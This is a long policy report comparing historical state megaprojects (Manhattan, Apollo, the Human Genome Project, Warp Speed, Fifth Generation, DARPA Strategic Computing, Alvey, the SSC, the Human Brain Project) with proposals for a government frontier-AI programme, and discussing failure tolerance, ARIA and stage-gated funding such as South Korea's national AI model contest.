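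The Human Genome Project's draft sequence covered 90% of the genome and had more than 150,000 gaps. In April 2003 the project announced an "essentially complete" sequence, which covered 92% and had fewer than 400 gaps. Scientists could not read the most repetitive stretches of DNA with the methods of the time, and another group filled in the rest in 2022. The project's leaders had to decide what counted as finished, even though their goal was concrete.

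Celera might well have produced a usable sequence without the public project, though probably not as early. Taxpayers paid for a sequence that anyone could use without charge. Akst, in *Billion dollar babies of the human genome*, reports a much larger benefit, nearly $800 billion in economic output, but that figure covers genomics and related industries, parts of which would surely have grown anyway.

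The project also set money aside to study its possible harms. The two American agencies spent 3% to 5% of their annual genome budgets on ethical, legal and social questions, such as how insurers and employers might misuse genetic information. Congress later required the genome institute to spend at least 5% of its research budget this way. An AI programme could also reserve a share of its budget for safety research, so that managers could not divert the money when they fell behind schedule.

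### Operation Warp Speed

The American government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 as a partnership between the health department and the Pentagon. It aimed to produce 300 million doses of safe and effective COVID-19 vaccine, with the first doses available by January 2021. The two departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 (about $16 billion in today's money), according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

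The programme backed six vaccine candidates of three types, so a flaw in one type would not necessarily have made the others fail. Moderna's and Pfizer's vaccines used mRNA, a molecule that tells the body's cells to make a protein from the virus. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca used a harmless virus to deliver similar instructions, while Novavax and the Sanofi-GSK partnership supplied the protein itself.

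Companies normally wait until a vaccine has passed its trials before they manufacture it on a large scale. Under Warp Speed, they started during the trials, and in some cases the government accepted the financial risk that it would have to throw the doses away. Companies also combined or overlapped trial phases, and some ran certain animal studies alongside human trials. Every company still collected early safety data from a small number of people before starting a large trial. The first two vaccines received emergency authorisation in December 2020, after trials that showed about 95% efficacy and monitored volunteers for about two months.

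The programme therefore tolerated a high risk of failure but fairly little risk to safety. Officials were willing to waste money on a vaccine that didn't work, but not to skip the trials that would show whether it worked or caused harm. The Food and Drug Administration, a separate agency with its own staff and standards, made the final decision on safety, a role that no regulator has for frontier AI.

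According to a later GAO report, the government signed production contracts for all six Warp Speed vaccine candidates between July and November 2020, with terms for payment and termination. None of the vaccines had been authorised at the time. Pfizer, which made one of the programme's two early successes, took no federal money for development. Its first contract guaranteed a buyer for 100 million doses at a total of $1.95 billion, but the government would pay only if regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered the doses.

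As well as signing contracts, officials used the Defense Production Act to prioritise 18 supply contracts, and the Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory expansions. Officials also worked with the State Department to speed up visas for foreign technicians, and asked for 16 Pentagon staff to handle quality control at two factories until the factories could hire their own.

Americans received their first COVID-19 vaccine shots on 14 December 2020, within seven months of Operation Warp Speed's launch. By the end of January 2021, however, companies had released only 63.7 million doses, and the US Government Accountability Office concluded that the programme had not yet met its production goal.

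The other four candidates did less well. Regulators authorised Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in February 2021 but later restricted it because of rare, dangerous blood clots, and they did not authorise Novavax's until July 2022. AstraZeneca's never got American authorisation, although many other countries used it. Sanofi and GSK reformulated theirs after it produced a weak response in older people, and it came too late for the American emergency. Only two of the six were ready by the January deadline, but both were excellent and their makers could produce them in huge quantities.

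### How the conditions compare with AI

The Congressional Research Service wrote its comparison because politicians wanted a Manhattan Project for energy. It concluded that the analogy had limited value, since energy research had several conflicting goals and private customers, and the threat was mainly economic. For AI, it also matters whether a programme has a clear goal, a government customer and an accepted threat, whether scientists already understand the basics, and whether private firms are already competing to reach the same result.

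| Condition | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Human Genome Project | Warp Speed | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear finish line | Yes: a working bomb | Yes: a landing and safe return | Mostly: 92% counted as complete | Yes: authorised doses | No: people disagree about what AGI is |
| Settled science | Partly: no chain reaction until December 1942 | Mostly: the physics was known, the Moon's surface was not | Mostly: the basic method existed but was slow | Partly: mRNA research existed, but no authorised vaccine | Partly: methods work, but results are hard to predict |
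| Government as only buyer | Yes | Yes | No: anyone could use the data free | At first, within the United States | No: businesses and consumers buy it |
| No private race under way | Yes | Yes | Yes, until 1998 | No: companies had already begun | No: companies lead the field |
| Threat the public accepts | Yes: the war, though the bomb was secret | Yes: Soviet success in space | None | Mostly: the pandemic | Disputed |

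Unsettled science may be the least serious of AI's disadvantages. On 1 December 1942, Groves told DuPont to begin designing and building plutonium facilities, one day before the physicist Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction. A programme can start before the science is settled if it has alternatives and enough money to correct its mistakes. But the physicists could say what they were looking for, while nobody can yet describe in advance the measurements that would show a superintelligent system to be safe.

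Defining when an AGI project has reached its goal is a harder problem, although a government could choose a narrower goal. One example is passing the test for AIR-10, a system that makes AI research teams ten times faster. A project to build a model that finds and repairs flaws in power station software could also have a measurable endpoint. Such a goal would make success easier to judge, but it would move the project away from the race to AGI that the US-China Commission proposed.

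The Human Genome Project after 1998 is the closest case to AI on these five conditions. It had no captive government market and no frightening enemy, and a private company, Celera, was trying to finish first. It survived partly because it made its data free to everyone, which Celera did not. A government AI laboratory would also need a purpose that companies do not serve, perhaps work with classified data or stronger protection for model weights.

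The Human Genome Project differs from a government AI project in resources and timing. The public scientists started eight years before Celera and had more than ten times its budget, whereas a government AI project would start behind companies that already have the leading models, the researchers and the chips. The genome project's openness is also a poor fit for national security. If the government published its model weights as quickly as the project published its sequences, China could have them the same day.

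Warp Speed is a better guide for a government that wants companies to do the work. It started when several firms were already developing vaccines, and it used public money and practical help to speed up their work. But those firms needed a buyer large enough to justify making millions of doses before they knew whether their vaccines worked. AI companies already have millions of customers, so a promise to buy would matter less to them unless it covered something their other customers don't want, such as a model that runs only inside a sealed military site. An independent regulator also told the government whether the vaccines were safe enough to use.

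The Manhattan Project is the closest precedent for a central AI project in its secrecy and possible military stakes, which is why it appeals to people who think AGI will be decisive. But no private industry was making atomic bombs in 1942. General Groves, who directed the project, could build an industry from scratch without taking a product from its owners, and DuPont, one of his contractors, could return to its ordinary business afterwards. A central AI project would have to compete with the existing industry, buy it or shut part of it down.

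Of the four programmes, Apollo is the least similar to an AI moonshot. The government was the only customer for a Moon landing, the whole world could see whether it had happened, and coming second would have given the Soviet Union prestige but not a weapon. Apollo's most useful lesson for AI may be NASA's response to the 1967 fire, after which it stopped flying astronauts until it had fixed the capsule.

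## Computing and science programmes that fell short

Governments have also run large research programmes that missed their goals, though people who call for a Manhattan Project for AI seldom mention them. In the early 1980s, Japan, the United States and Britain each funded a programme of research on more intelligent computers. These programmes resemble an AI moonshot more closely than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme does, because they worked on an early form of the same technology, and the American and British ones began partly out of fear of foreign competition. Two later science projects, an American particle collider and a European attempt to simulate the brain, fell short for different reasons.

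### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan started first, in 1982, when its Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project to develop a computer that could draw conclusions from stored knowledge. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) over ten years and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

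The project's central institute, ICOT, chose logic programming at the start, and its *Aim of the Project* names this one method as the basis of the whole system. An ordinary program is a list of steps, but in logic programming the programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Given that Aiko is Ben's mother, that Ben is Chie's father and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can infer that Aiko is Chie's grandmother. ICOT planned to make huge numbers of these inferences at once, on special machines with many processors.

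Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project did build its machines. The IPSJ Computer Museum, an online museum of Japanese computing, describes the result as the world's fastest and largest computer for processing knowledge. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) praised the "enormous gains" from parallel processing and the use of logic to design hardware and software together. Bibel specialised in automated reasoning, so he was likely to share the project's main assumption.

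But few people outside the project wanted such a computer. A processor designed for logic programs may run them faster than an ordinary processor of the same age, but it sells in small numbers, so its makers can't afford to redesign it often. Makers of general-purpose chips sell millions and improve them every year or two, so an ordinary machine can soon run the same program about as fast for less money, and can run everything else as well.

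ICOT's last work reflected this change. According to KubeDojo's online history *The Japanese Threat*, a two-year follow-on project moved the software to standard Unix machines from 1993, and the institute closed in March 1995. ICOT also released its software for free. Boston Global Forum's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* (2025) calls the overall project a commercial failure, but one that advanced the theory of running logic programs in parallel.

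The project met much of its technical aim, but that aim mattered less than the ministry had hoped. Today's leading AI systems learn from enormous amounts of data rather than following rules written by programmers. More money for logic machines would probably not have changed this.

### DARPA's Strategic Computing programme

Roland and Shiman (2002) write in *Strategic Computing* that the Fifth Generation project alarmed many members of Congress more than the Soviet Union did. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, commissioned their history and then withdrew its funding. The official responsible thought that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one against it.

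Between 1983 and 1993, DARPA spent an extra $1 billion ($2.5 billion to $3 billion at today's prices) on the Strategic Computing programme. The agency wanted machines that could see, hear, speak and think like a person.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, pictured the programme as a pyramid. Better chips at the bottom would lead to faster computers, which would run better AI software, which would produce machine intelligence at the top. He wanted to support the whole field and follow the research wherever it led. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, believed that Congress and the armed forces would pay only for specific products with set dates. His colleague Clint Kelly helped choose three products that Kahn's research seemed likely to make possible and that would appeal to the armed forces, according to the Good Science Project.

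The two men never reconciled their plans. Work on the three products began at the same time as the research they depended on, so engineers had to use existing technology while waiting for inventions that might never come.

The Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-ton driverless vehicle intended for the army, suffered most from this. The defence company Martin Marietta tested it near Denver. In May 1985 the vehicle drove itself just over a kilometre in under 18 minutes, which is slower than walking pace but, DARPA claimed, 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. Shadows, road repairs and dirt on the asphalt confused its vision system, as did the low autumn sun glittering on polished pebbles in the road surface. The engineers had hoped for one program that could follow any road, but they needed different programs for flat ground, hills and curves.

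Frequent public demonstrations made things worse. DARPA treated the vehicle as the programme's showpiece and could not let it fail in front of Congress and the press, so Martin Marietta concentrated on passing the next test. One contractor's obstacle-avoidance software worked on roads but not in a car park. University researchers were supposed to try riskier ideas on the vehicle, but its engineers had little time for them. Carnegie Mellon University built its own cheaper vehicle, Navlab, from a commercial van.

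By November 1987 the army vehicle could reach 20 kilometres an hour and steer around plastic bins. A review panel visited the site the day after a demonstration of the vehicle, and the Carnegie Mellon researcher Takeo Kanade complained that the project was "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and cancelled the project in April 1988. The army had never asked for a robotic combat vehicle and showed little interest in this one. One officer objected that it was huge, slow and painted white, although it was only an experimental vehicle.

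The work still had value. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) credits the vehicle with the next major advance in autonomous outdoor driving. The first three years of work on the vehicle cost a little over $13 million, a small part of the programme's budget.

The other two projects had military backing. The Pilot's Associate was meant to be an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. With money and support from the air force, it produced some useful components, but it ended before it became anything like a robot co-pilot. Battle Management did better, giving the navy two working systems for planning and analysis. Pacific Fleet headquarters used the test version as if it were a finished product and worked with DARPA to improve it.

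### Why machine intelligence did not arrive

Software held the programme back more than hardware. DARPA put much of its hope in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and wanted a general version adaptable to almost any task. Contractors could make expert systems work for particular jobs, but they could not combine the parts into a general system. The new parallel computers were very fast but hard to program for most uses.

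Roland and Shiman find that expert systems and computer vision, the two fields that seemed most promising at the start, disappointed most. Speech recognition and language software met or exceeded the ambitious targets set in 1983. Even the country's leading computer scientists were therefore poor at predicting which parts of AI would advance.

The programme also paid little attention to neural networks, the learning systems behind most of today's AI. Carnegie Mellon later used them in its second Navlab, which reached 62 miles an hour on a highway. Investing more in neural networks in 1983 would probably not have produced modern AI, because researchers lacked the data and computing power. But it would have sustained a line of research that proved far more important than the one DARPA preferred.

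The programme's leadership changed almost as often as its plans. By the end of 1985 the programme had spent over $100 million and was running 92 projects at 60 institutions, but most of the officials who had planned it had left. Over the decade, managers tried at least eight ways of making the parts fit together. Budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 took up much of the new leadership's time.

In the late 1980s DARPA gave up on machine intelligence and moved towards very fast computers for scientific calculations. The shift was a reasonable response to what was working, since the programme had helped to make parallel computing practical and had paid for a service that let university researchers have their own chip designs manufactured. But DARPA never publicly explained the change. According to Roland and Shiman, only the accountants noticed when the programme ended on 30 June 1993.

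### Did one logistics tool repay the money?

Defenders of DARPA's AI spending often cite the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), a computer program that helped American planners schedule the movement of troops and equipment to Saudi Arabia during the Gulf War. Hedberg (2002) attributes to Victor Reis, a director of DARPA, the claim that DART repaid the agency's entire investment in AI over 30 years within a few months.

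The claim differs between accounts in how much spending DART repaid. By the mid-1990s researchers in the field were citing a Commerce Department report for a bigger version, in which DART had repaid 30 years of AI research by the whole US government. Roland and Shiman give a smaller version covering only the AI work within Strategic Computing, which they introduce with "is said to have". In all three versions DART paid for itself many times over, but none includes a figure for the savings or an explanation of how anyone calculated them.

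A saving on that scale is not impossible, since the war cost roughly $61 billion and a reduction of less than 2% would have covered the whole cost of Strategic Computing. But DART dealt only with transport, and the encyclopaedia article *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool* says the military received a working prototype at the beginning of Operation Desert Storm in 1991. American forces had been moving to the Gulf since August 1990, so DART can't have improved the plans for the first months of the deployment.

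A fair calculation would also have to subtract what planners could have achieved with their older methods. Reis ran DARPA, which had funded the work, during the war. He was well placed to hear from the military, but he also had a budget to defend. DART was probably very useful, but his claim that it repaid decades of research is best treated as an enthusiastic remark. The programme had aimed for machine intelligence, and a good scheduling tool falls far short of that.

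### Britain's Alvey Programme

Britain was also worried about foreign competition. In April 1983 a minister told the House of Lords that the computer industry had asked for a committee because of the growing threat from overseas (Hansard, 1983). The resulting Alvey Programme was worth £350 million over five years, or well over £1 billion at today's prices. Keliher's *Policy-making in information technology* (1987) gives June 1988 as its planned end.

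Alvey funded "pre-competitive" research, meaning work at an early enough stage for rival companies to share. Companies and universities worked together on knowledge-based systems, software engineering, advanced chips and human-computer interaction. Keliher points out that this was odd for a government that opposed picking winners and believed in competition, because it had picked a few technologies to support and was paying competitors to collaborate.

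The programme paid for joint research but not for turning the results into products. If two companies and a university invented a better way to design chips, public money would cover the work up to that shared result. Each company would then have to pay for its own product and factory and find customers, against much larger American and Japanese rivals. The programme had no buyer of its own. The Ministry of Defence helped to fund it, but when an MP asked the defence secretary in 1988 to explain its purpose, a defence minister answered that it was "primarily a matter" for the trade secretary (Hansard, 1988).

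Alvey did not secure the British computer industry. In 1989 a Franco-Italian company acquired the chip maker Inmos, and in 1990 Fujitsu, which had taken part in Japan's Fifth Generation project, bought 80% of ICL, Britain's largest computer manufacturer. These sales had many causes, and a research programme of Alvey's size could hardly have prevented them, but they do show that good research is not enough to create a successful industry.

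Britain examined its Alvey programme in public. The National Audit Office's *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology* (1988) assessed the programme's value for money while it was still running. The trade department and the research council then commissioned a full evaluation, *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (Guy, 1991). Strategic Computing cost considerably more but did not receive that kind of review.

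### The Superconducting Super Collider

The scientists behind the Superconducting Super Collider, by contrast, knew fairly well what they wanted to build. It would have been the world's largest particle accelerator, colliding protons in an 87-kilometre circular tunnel in Texas to study the basic constituents of matter.

The Department of Energy told Congress in 1987 that the Superconducting Super Collider would cost $5.3 billion. By 1991 the estimate was $8.25 billion, and in June 1993 GAO's *Federal Research* (1993) put the total above $11 billion. The 1991 figure left out $1.2 billion that the department expected other sources to pay. Limits on annual funding would add another $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion, because a project funded more slowly has to keep its staff and contractors for longer.

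GAO also found that the main contractor and the department were slow to tell Congress about the increases. The department's projection assumed unrestricted funding for the collider after 1998, which GAO thought might be unrealistic. The department strongly disputed some of GAO's conclusions, according to AIP's *Pessimistic Report Issued by GAO on SSC* (1993).

Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in October 1993, after spending about $2 billion on it and before it had produced any physics results. *A bridge too far* (Riordan, 2016) argues that the project was beyond the management capacity of American high-energy physicists, and that they would have had a much better chance of success with a smaller collider. The cancellation left the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory, as the only candidate for the next big machine. Physicists used it to discover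 the Higgs boson in 2012.

The Manhattan Project had survived a much larger overrun, but in secret and in wartime. The collider's overruns were public, the Cold War had just ended, and GAO expected no direct benefit to national security, according to its *Superconducting Super Collider Cost and Schedule* (1993). A government AI project would have a stronger security argument than the collider did, but would probably face more scrutiny than the Manhattan Project.

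### Europe's Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project kept much closer to its budget than the collider did, but it fell well short of its original goal. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, wanted to re-create the human brain in a computer. The project began in 2013 with a budget of €1 billion, according to Research Professional News' *The successes and setbacks of the Human Brain Project*. It finished in September 2023 after spending about €607 million, of which EOC's *Final Human Brain Project Summit* attributes €406 million to the European Union.

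Many neuroscientists doubted from the start that anyone knew enough about the brain to simulate it. The dispute escalated in 2014, when Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut much of the research on cognition. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that 18 laboratories left and more than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest to the European Commission. The project dissolved the committee the following year and shifted its emphasis towards shared tools and data.

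The Human Brain Project did not simulate a human brain. It did produce more than 3,000 academic papers and 160 digital tools, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Neuroscience project completes 10-year runtime* (2023). It also created EBRAINS, an online platform where researchers can share brain data and run simulations. A journalist interviewed for Marketplace's *After a decade, the EU draws the curtains* called the platform perhaps the project's most important outcome.

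Helmholtz's *Successful Pioneering Work* (2024) reports that an expert panel appointed by the European Commission concluded that the project had made significant contributions with a lasting impact. Helmholtz is a German research organisation, and one of its centres took part in the project. The panel's conclusion is compatible with the critics' complaint, because a decade of funding for good laboratories will normally produce useful science whether or not the headline goal makes sense.

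The project may have needed its headline goal to win funding. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, told Scientific American he wasn't sure it would have got money without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, the goal that secured the funding also ensured that people would remember the project as a failure.

### How often large projects overrun

These five programmes are included here because they disappointed, so they can't show how often large projects go wrong. The best-known figures on that come from Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford specialist in large projects. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which he wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner, draws on records of more than 16,000 projects, from railways and dams to computer systems. Only 8.5% met both their budget and schedule, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

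Solar power projects went over budget by about 1% on average, and IT projects by 73%. Most IT projects had far smaller overruns than that, but 18% went at least 50% over budget, and the average overrun in this group was 447%. Anyone who budgets for a typical IT project will therefore be unprepared for the very large overruns that account for much of the average. Flyvbjerg blames both honest optimism and promoters who understate costs to get approval. He advises planners to start with the results of similar past projects instead of their own estimates.

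The collider fits this pattern well because most of its budget was for construction, but research programmes fit it less well. A railway has a fixed specification, so its final cost can be compared with the original estimate. A research programme can cost exactly what was planned and still fail because its idea doesn't work, or it can stay within budget because its managers quietly chose an easier goal. The Fifth Generation project and the Human Brain Project would not look especially bad in a table of cost overruns.

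Unlike a half-built bridge, a half-finished research programme can also be valuable, because it may already have produced the discovery that matters or shown cheaply that there is nothing to find. Planners can compare a new railway with hundreds of earlier ones, but there have been only a handful of national AI programmes, and none of them tried to train a frontier model.

A government AI project would involve both construction and research. Flyvbjerg's method suits the construction of data centres and power supply, because companies have built many similar facilities and the government could compare their recent costs. There is no comparable record for the research that determines whether the finished model is any good. Applying an average overrun to the whole budget would therefore produce a figure that looked precise but left out the main uncertainty.

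### Which causes would apply to AI now

Four causes of trouble recur in these programmes, although no programme suffered badly from all of them.

| Programme | Early commitment to one approach | Goal changed during the programme | Committed user | What helped to win the money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fifth Generation | Yes: logic programming on special machines | Little | No market for the machines | A new kind of intelligent computer |
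| Strategic Computing | Partly: expert systems, but many types of computer | Yes: from machine intelligence to fast calculation | Navy and air force, but not the army | Three military products with dates |
| Alvey | Partly: four chosen fields | Little | None for finished products | A more competitive British industry |
| Super Collider | Yes: one very large machine | No, but the cost doubled | Physicists, who were not paying | A low first estimate |
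| Human Brain Project | Yes: simulation | Yes: towards shared tools and data | Neuroscientists, many of whom objected | A simulated human brain |

Committing early to one approach is less risky for AI now than it was in 1982, because today's main approach already works and has millions of paying users. But methods within it still change quickly, as they did with OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

A government AI project could face a version of the Fifth Generation project's problem with cheaper machines. Modern AI chips are also specialised, but their makers sell enough of them to keep improving the design. A government that ordered its own chip for a single project would not have those sales. Commercial models could also overtake a government's general model before it was finished, although a somewhat weaker model could still be the best one available for classified work.

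The lack of a committed user is the easiest of the four problems to avoid. Intelligence agencies and the armed forces already use AI, and some could state what they need before the money is spent. The contrast between the navy's planning systems and the army's unwanted vehicle suggests these users should also help pay for the work and test early versions. A project whose only stated goal is artificial general intelligence has no such user, because no agency is responsible for adopting it.

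Changes of goal are harder to judge. Strategic Computing's managers were right to move money away from expert systems once these had disappointed, and the Human Brain Project's platform may be more useful than a bad simulation would have been. Managers do harm when they change the goal without saying so, because nobody can then tell whether the programme failed or they learned something. An AI programme will almost certainly have to revise its goals, because the most advanced systems change every few months. It could publish each revision with the reason for it and keep reporting progress against the original target.

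Promises made to win funding are probably the greatest danger for an AI programme now. They are not always harmful, since Kennedy's promise of a Moon landing helped keep Apollo on course. But the physics of a Moon landing was largely known, whereas Cooper promised products that depended on discoveries nobody had made. A promise to reach AGI by a certain year would also depend on such discoveries, and no agreed test would show whether the programme had kept it.

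Managers would need something to show Congress in the meantime, and scores on public AI tests would be the obvious choice. A team under pressure can train a model to do well on one test without making it much better at the work the test is supposed to represent, just as Martin Marietta's engineers prepared their vehicle for one stretch of road. Trials with the programme's users, on tasks the developers have not seen, would be harder to prepare for in this way. They would also produce more public failures, which Strategic Computing's managers had been trying to avoid.

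## How much failure a public programme can tolerate

Strategic Computing's managers had good reason to avoid public failures, because officials may have to explain a failed project to a hostile committee but are not called to explain why they rejected one that would have worked.

Hauwiller and Alberto, in *Risky Business*, trace American caution to Congress. Its members need results to show voters and must look careful with taxpayers' money, so they prefer projects that are likely to succeed soon. Pentagon managers, whose budgets depend on Congress, learn to prefer them too. One specialist surveyed for *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) said that "risk tolerance is almost zero for programmatic failure".

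Audits can make agencies more cautious. State agencies in New South Wales spent A$246 million over three years on cancelled IT projects and an abandoned application, according to an audit summarised in ASPI's *Anthropic cracks quantum-safe maths — in theory* (2026). A total like that counts failing projects that managers stopped promptly along with those they let continue for years, and an agency could reduce next year's figure by cancelling nothing. Britain's National Audit Office, however, wants UKRI, the country's main public research funder, to support "well-managed risk taking", according to The Independent.

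Annual budgets are a less obvious obstacle to stopping weak projects. If an agency stops a £10 million project in January and its financial year ends in March, it may have only weeks to find another use for the money before losing it, so keeping the project going is easier.

### DARPA's questions and temporary managers

DARPA has funded many failures since 1958 and survived them. Applicants for its funding must answer questions that George Heilmeier, its director in the mid-1970s, drew up. They must explain without jargon what they are trying to do, how it is done today and what the limits are. They must also say what is new in their approach, why it should work, who would care if it worked, and what the risks, cost and timetable are. Finally, they must set out the midterm and final "exams" that will show whether the project is succeeding.

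Answering these questions makes failure easier to recognise and to defend, because the manager has already written down what might go wrong, though it doesn't make a project more likely to work. The last question would be hard to answer for a proposal to build AGI by 2030, since nobody agrees on what test would show success. It would be easier for the Genesis Mission's $60 million nuclear project, which has numerical targets.

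DARPA's programme managers usually stay for three to five years. Pierre Azoulay, an MIT economist, mentioned this fixed end date in 2021 when British MPs asked how such an agency could avoid funding its friends (Parallel Parliament, 2021). A manager who is leaving anyway gains little by protecting a weak project, and the next one can close it without admitting a mistake. Turnover can also harm a programme, as it did Strategic Computing when most of its planners left within about two years.

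DARPA has no laboratories of its own, which makes cancelling a project less disruptive. A university or company loses a contract, but no government site closes. A central AI project with its own guarded data centre and vetted staff would be much harder to stop. However, Peter Highnam, then DARPA's deputy director, told the same MPs that the agency had rigorous technical and financial reviews and could not operate without them.

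### ARIA's legal right to fail

Britain borrowed much of this model for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created in 2022. In a press release quoted by New Statesman (2023), ministers had promised that ARIA would have "a much higher tolerance for failure than is normal". The ARIA Act put the promise into law by letting the agency give "particular weight" to the possible benefits of research that "carries a high risk of failure". The Act also prevents ministers from dissolving ARIA in its first ten years, so one bad year cannot easily end it.

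ARIA can cite the clause when asked why it funded a failed project, but how it handles weak projects matters more. Ilan Gur, its first chief executive, described the process in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025). Every quarter, programme directors check whether each project is still likely to contribute and rate it red, amber or green. One director decided within six months that two of his projects were not what he had expected, and ARIA moved to close them. Gur said the agency celebrated red ratings because they showed that it was learning. He was describing his own agency, and two projects are a small sample, but few public bodies volunteer such examples.

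ARIA spent £152 million of its authorised £184 million in 2025–26. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025—26* (2026) explains that the agency does not aim to use up its limit, because directors need to be able to stop or expand projects during the year. That is a sensible policy, although outsiders can't easily tell whether money went unspent because of deliberate restraint or because contracts took longer than planned.

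Formal reviews have been favourable so far. ARIA received a clean external audit, and its internal auditors gave the top rating to three of the four areas they examined that year. The fourth, the diversity of job applicants, needed some improvement. These audits check whether ARIA controls its money and data properly, but it is too early to judge most of the research. ARIA now lists managing its portfolio too passively among its top strategic risks, so its leaders evidently worry that they may stop too few projects.

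ARIA has already had to change course on one of its AI programmes. Safeguarded AI aims to develop mathematical tools for checking that an AI system will behave safely, and ARIA had set aside £18 million to adapt machine-learning models to work with them. In November 2025 it dropped the plan for specialised AI systems because commercial models had improved faster than it expected, according to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* records that the £18 million went to the tools instead, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now marks the call for proposals as cancelled. The same could happen to a government frontier model on a larger scale. ARIA noticed early, moved the money and published its reasons, which DARPA never did when it gave up on machine intelligence.

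ARIA's worst publicity has been about who received its money more than about its failed research. Amin and Wichers reported in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that the recipients included Rain Neuromorphics, an American chip company that got nearly £9 million and may no longer be trading. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding went to teams based in Britain. Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026) reported that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, later resigned after critics accused him of a conflict of interest for taking a senior job at Anthropic.

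A legal right to fail is not a defence against complaints like these, and it shouldn't be. An AI moonshot would probably attract more of them, because there are so few frontier AI companies that officials, advisers and contractors will often know one another.

### Stopping projects on schedule

A stage gate is a planned decision point at which a project must meet stated criteria to receive more money. The Genesis Mission's two phases work this way, as did NASA's search for a company to fly astronauts to the International Space Station. Hauwiller and Alberto describe how NASA gave five companies $50 million in 2010 and four companies almost $270 million in 2011, before choosing Boeing and SpaceX for the main contracts in 2014. Boeing's capsule then had serious problems, but NASA could still use SpaceX's.

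South Korea is using stage gates to choose national AI models. In August 2025 its science ministry picked five teams, led by LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, NC AI, SK Telecom and Upstage, and offered them chips, data and other support. Their models were to reach at least 95% of the performance of the leading foreign ones. The ministry planned to review the teams about every six months and eliminate some until two remained.

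The first review, in January 2026, gave 40 points for standard AI tests, 35 for experts' judgements and 25 for users' opinions. LG scored highest. The ministry eliminated NC AI because of its low score. Naver Cloud scored well enough to continue, but the ministry eliminated it because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese model, and so broke a rule that the work must be independent. The ministry then opened a place for another team. Naver Cloud and NC AI chose not to compete for it, and a start-up, Motif Technologies, won it.

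Announcing from the start that most teams will be eliminated makes it politically easier to drop them, because critics cannot credibly call an expected loss a scandal. A minister who had promised that a single national champion would succeed would find it much harder to stop funding it.

The Korean contest also shows how a gate can go wrong. The teams and their critics were still arguing about what counted as independent after the first models had been built, when it was too late to design around the rule. Six months is also a short time to prove an unusual idea, so the first review will probably favour teams that improve a familiar design over those with a new one, who may have little to show by then. If the government wants something companies aren't already trying, it may need to give some projects a longer first stage.

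### Solyndra and the rest of the loans

The American energy loan programme is the standard example of one failure overshadowing a whole portfolio. Congress created it in 2005 to lend to innovative energy and car projects. Solyndra, a Californian company, borrowed to make tube-shaped solar panels that needed no silicon. When silicon became cheap, ordinary panels undercut them, and in 2011 Solyndra collapsed and defaulted on $528 million. Two other borrowers, the car maker Fisker and the solar company Abound, also failed. The programme also lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid it nine years early.

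Hauwiller and Alberto point out that by 2014 the programme had collected $810 million in interest, against losses of $780 million. It is therefore unfair to judge the programme by Solyndra alone, but taxpayers did not necessarily profit, because the government also pays interest on the money it lends. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2015 that the Energy Department expected a net cost of about $2.2 billion over the full life of the loans. That was less than a tenth of the amount the department had lent or guaranteed, a reasonable price if the loans brought useful technologies to market sooner.

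Hauwiller and Alberto want agencies to copy venture capitalists, who expect most investments to fail and a few to pay for the rest. But venture capitalists own part of the companies that succeed, whereas the government got back only its loan and interest from Tesla, with no share of the company's later rise in value. Successful loans on those terms could never cover many failed ones. Supporters of a public AI programme that makes grants or loans should therefore expect it to lose money, and will need to defend it by its benefits to security or science.

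The loan office has a good way of judging itself, which is to check whether total losses have stayed within the amount it budgeted for. It doesn't expect every loan to perform. An AI programme could likewise publish an estimate of its expected losses before its first project fails, so that nobody mistakes the estimate for an excuse.

### The odds for ten projects

Suppose a government funds ten independent AI projects, each with a 10% chance of success, and one success would justify the whole programme. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which leaves a 65% chance of at least one success. Even a good programme of this kind can therefore fail completely, and the government will usually have to explain at least eight failed projects.

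Now suppose all ten projects depend on one condition, such as a new type of chip arriving on time, and that the condition holds half the time. When it holds, each project has a 20% chance of success. When it doesn't, they all fail. Each project still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to about 45%:

0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.45

Adding more projects hardly helps, because they all depend on the same condition. Making half of them depend on an independent condition instead, such as a different chip, would help more.

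| Arrangement | Chance of at least one success, ten projects | Chance of at least one success, twenty projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every project independent | 65% | 88% |
| All dependent on one condition | 45% | 49% |
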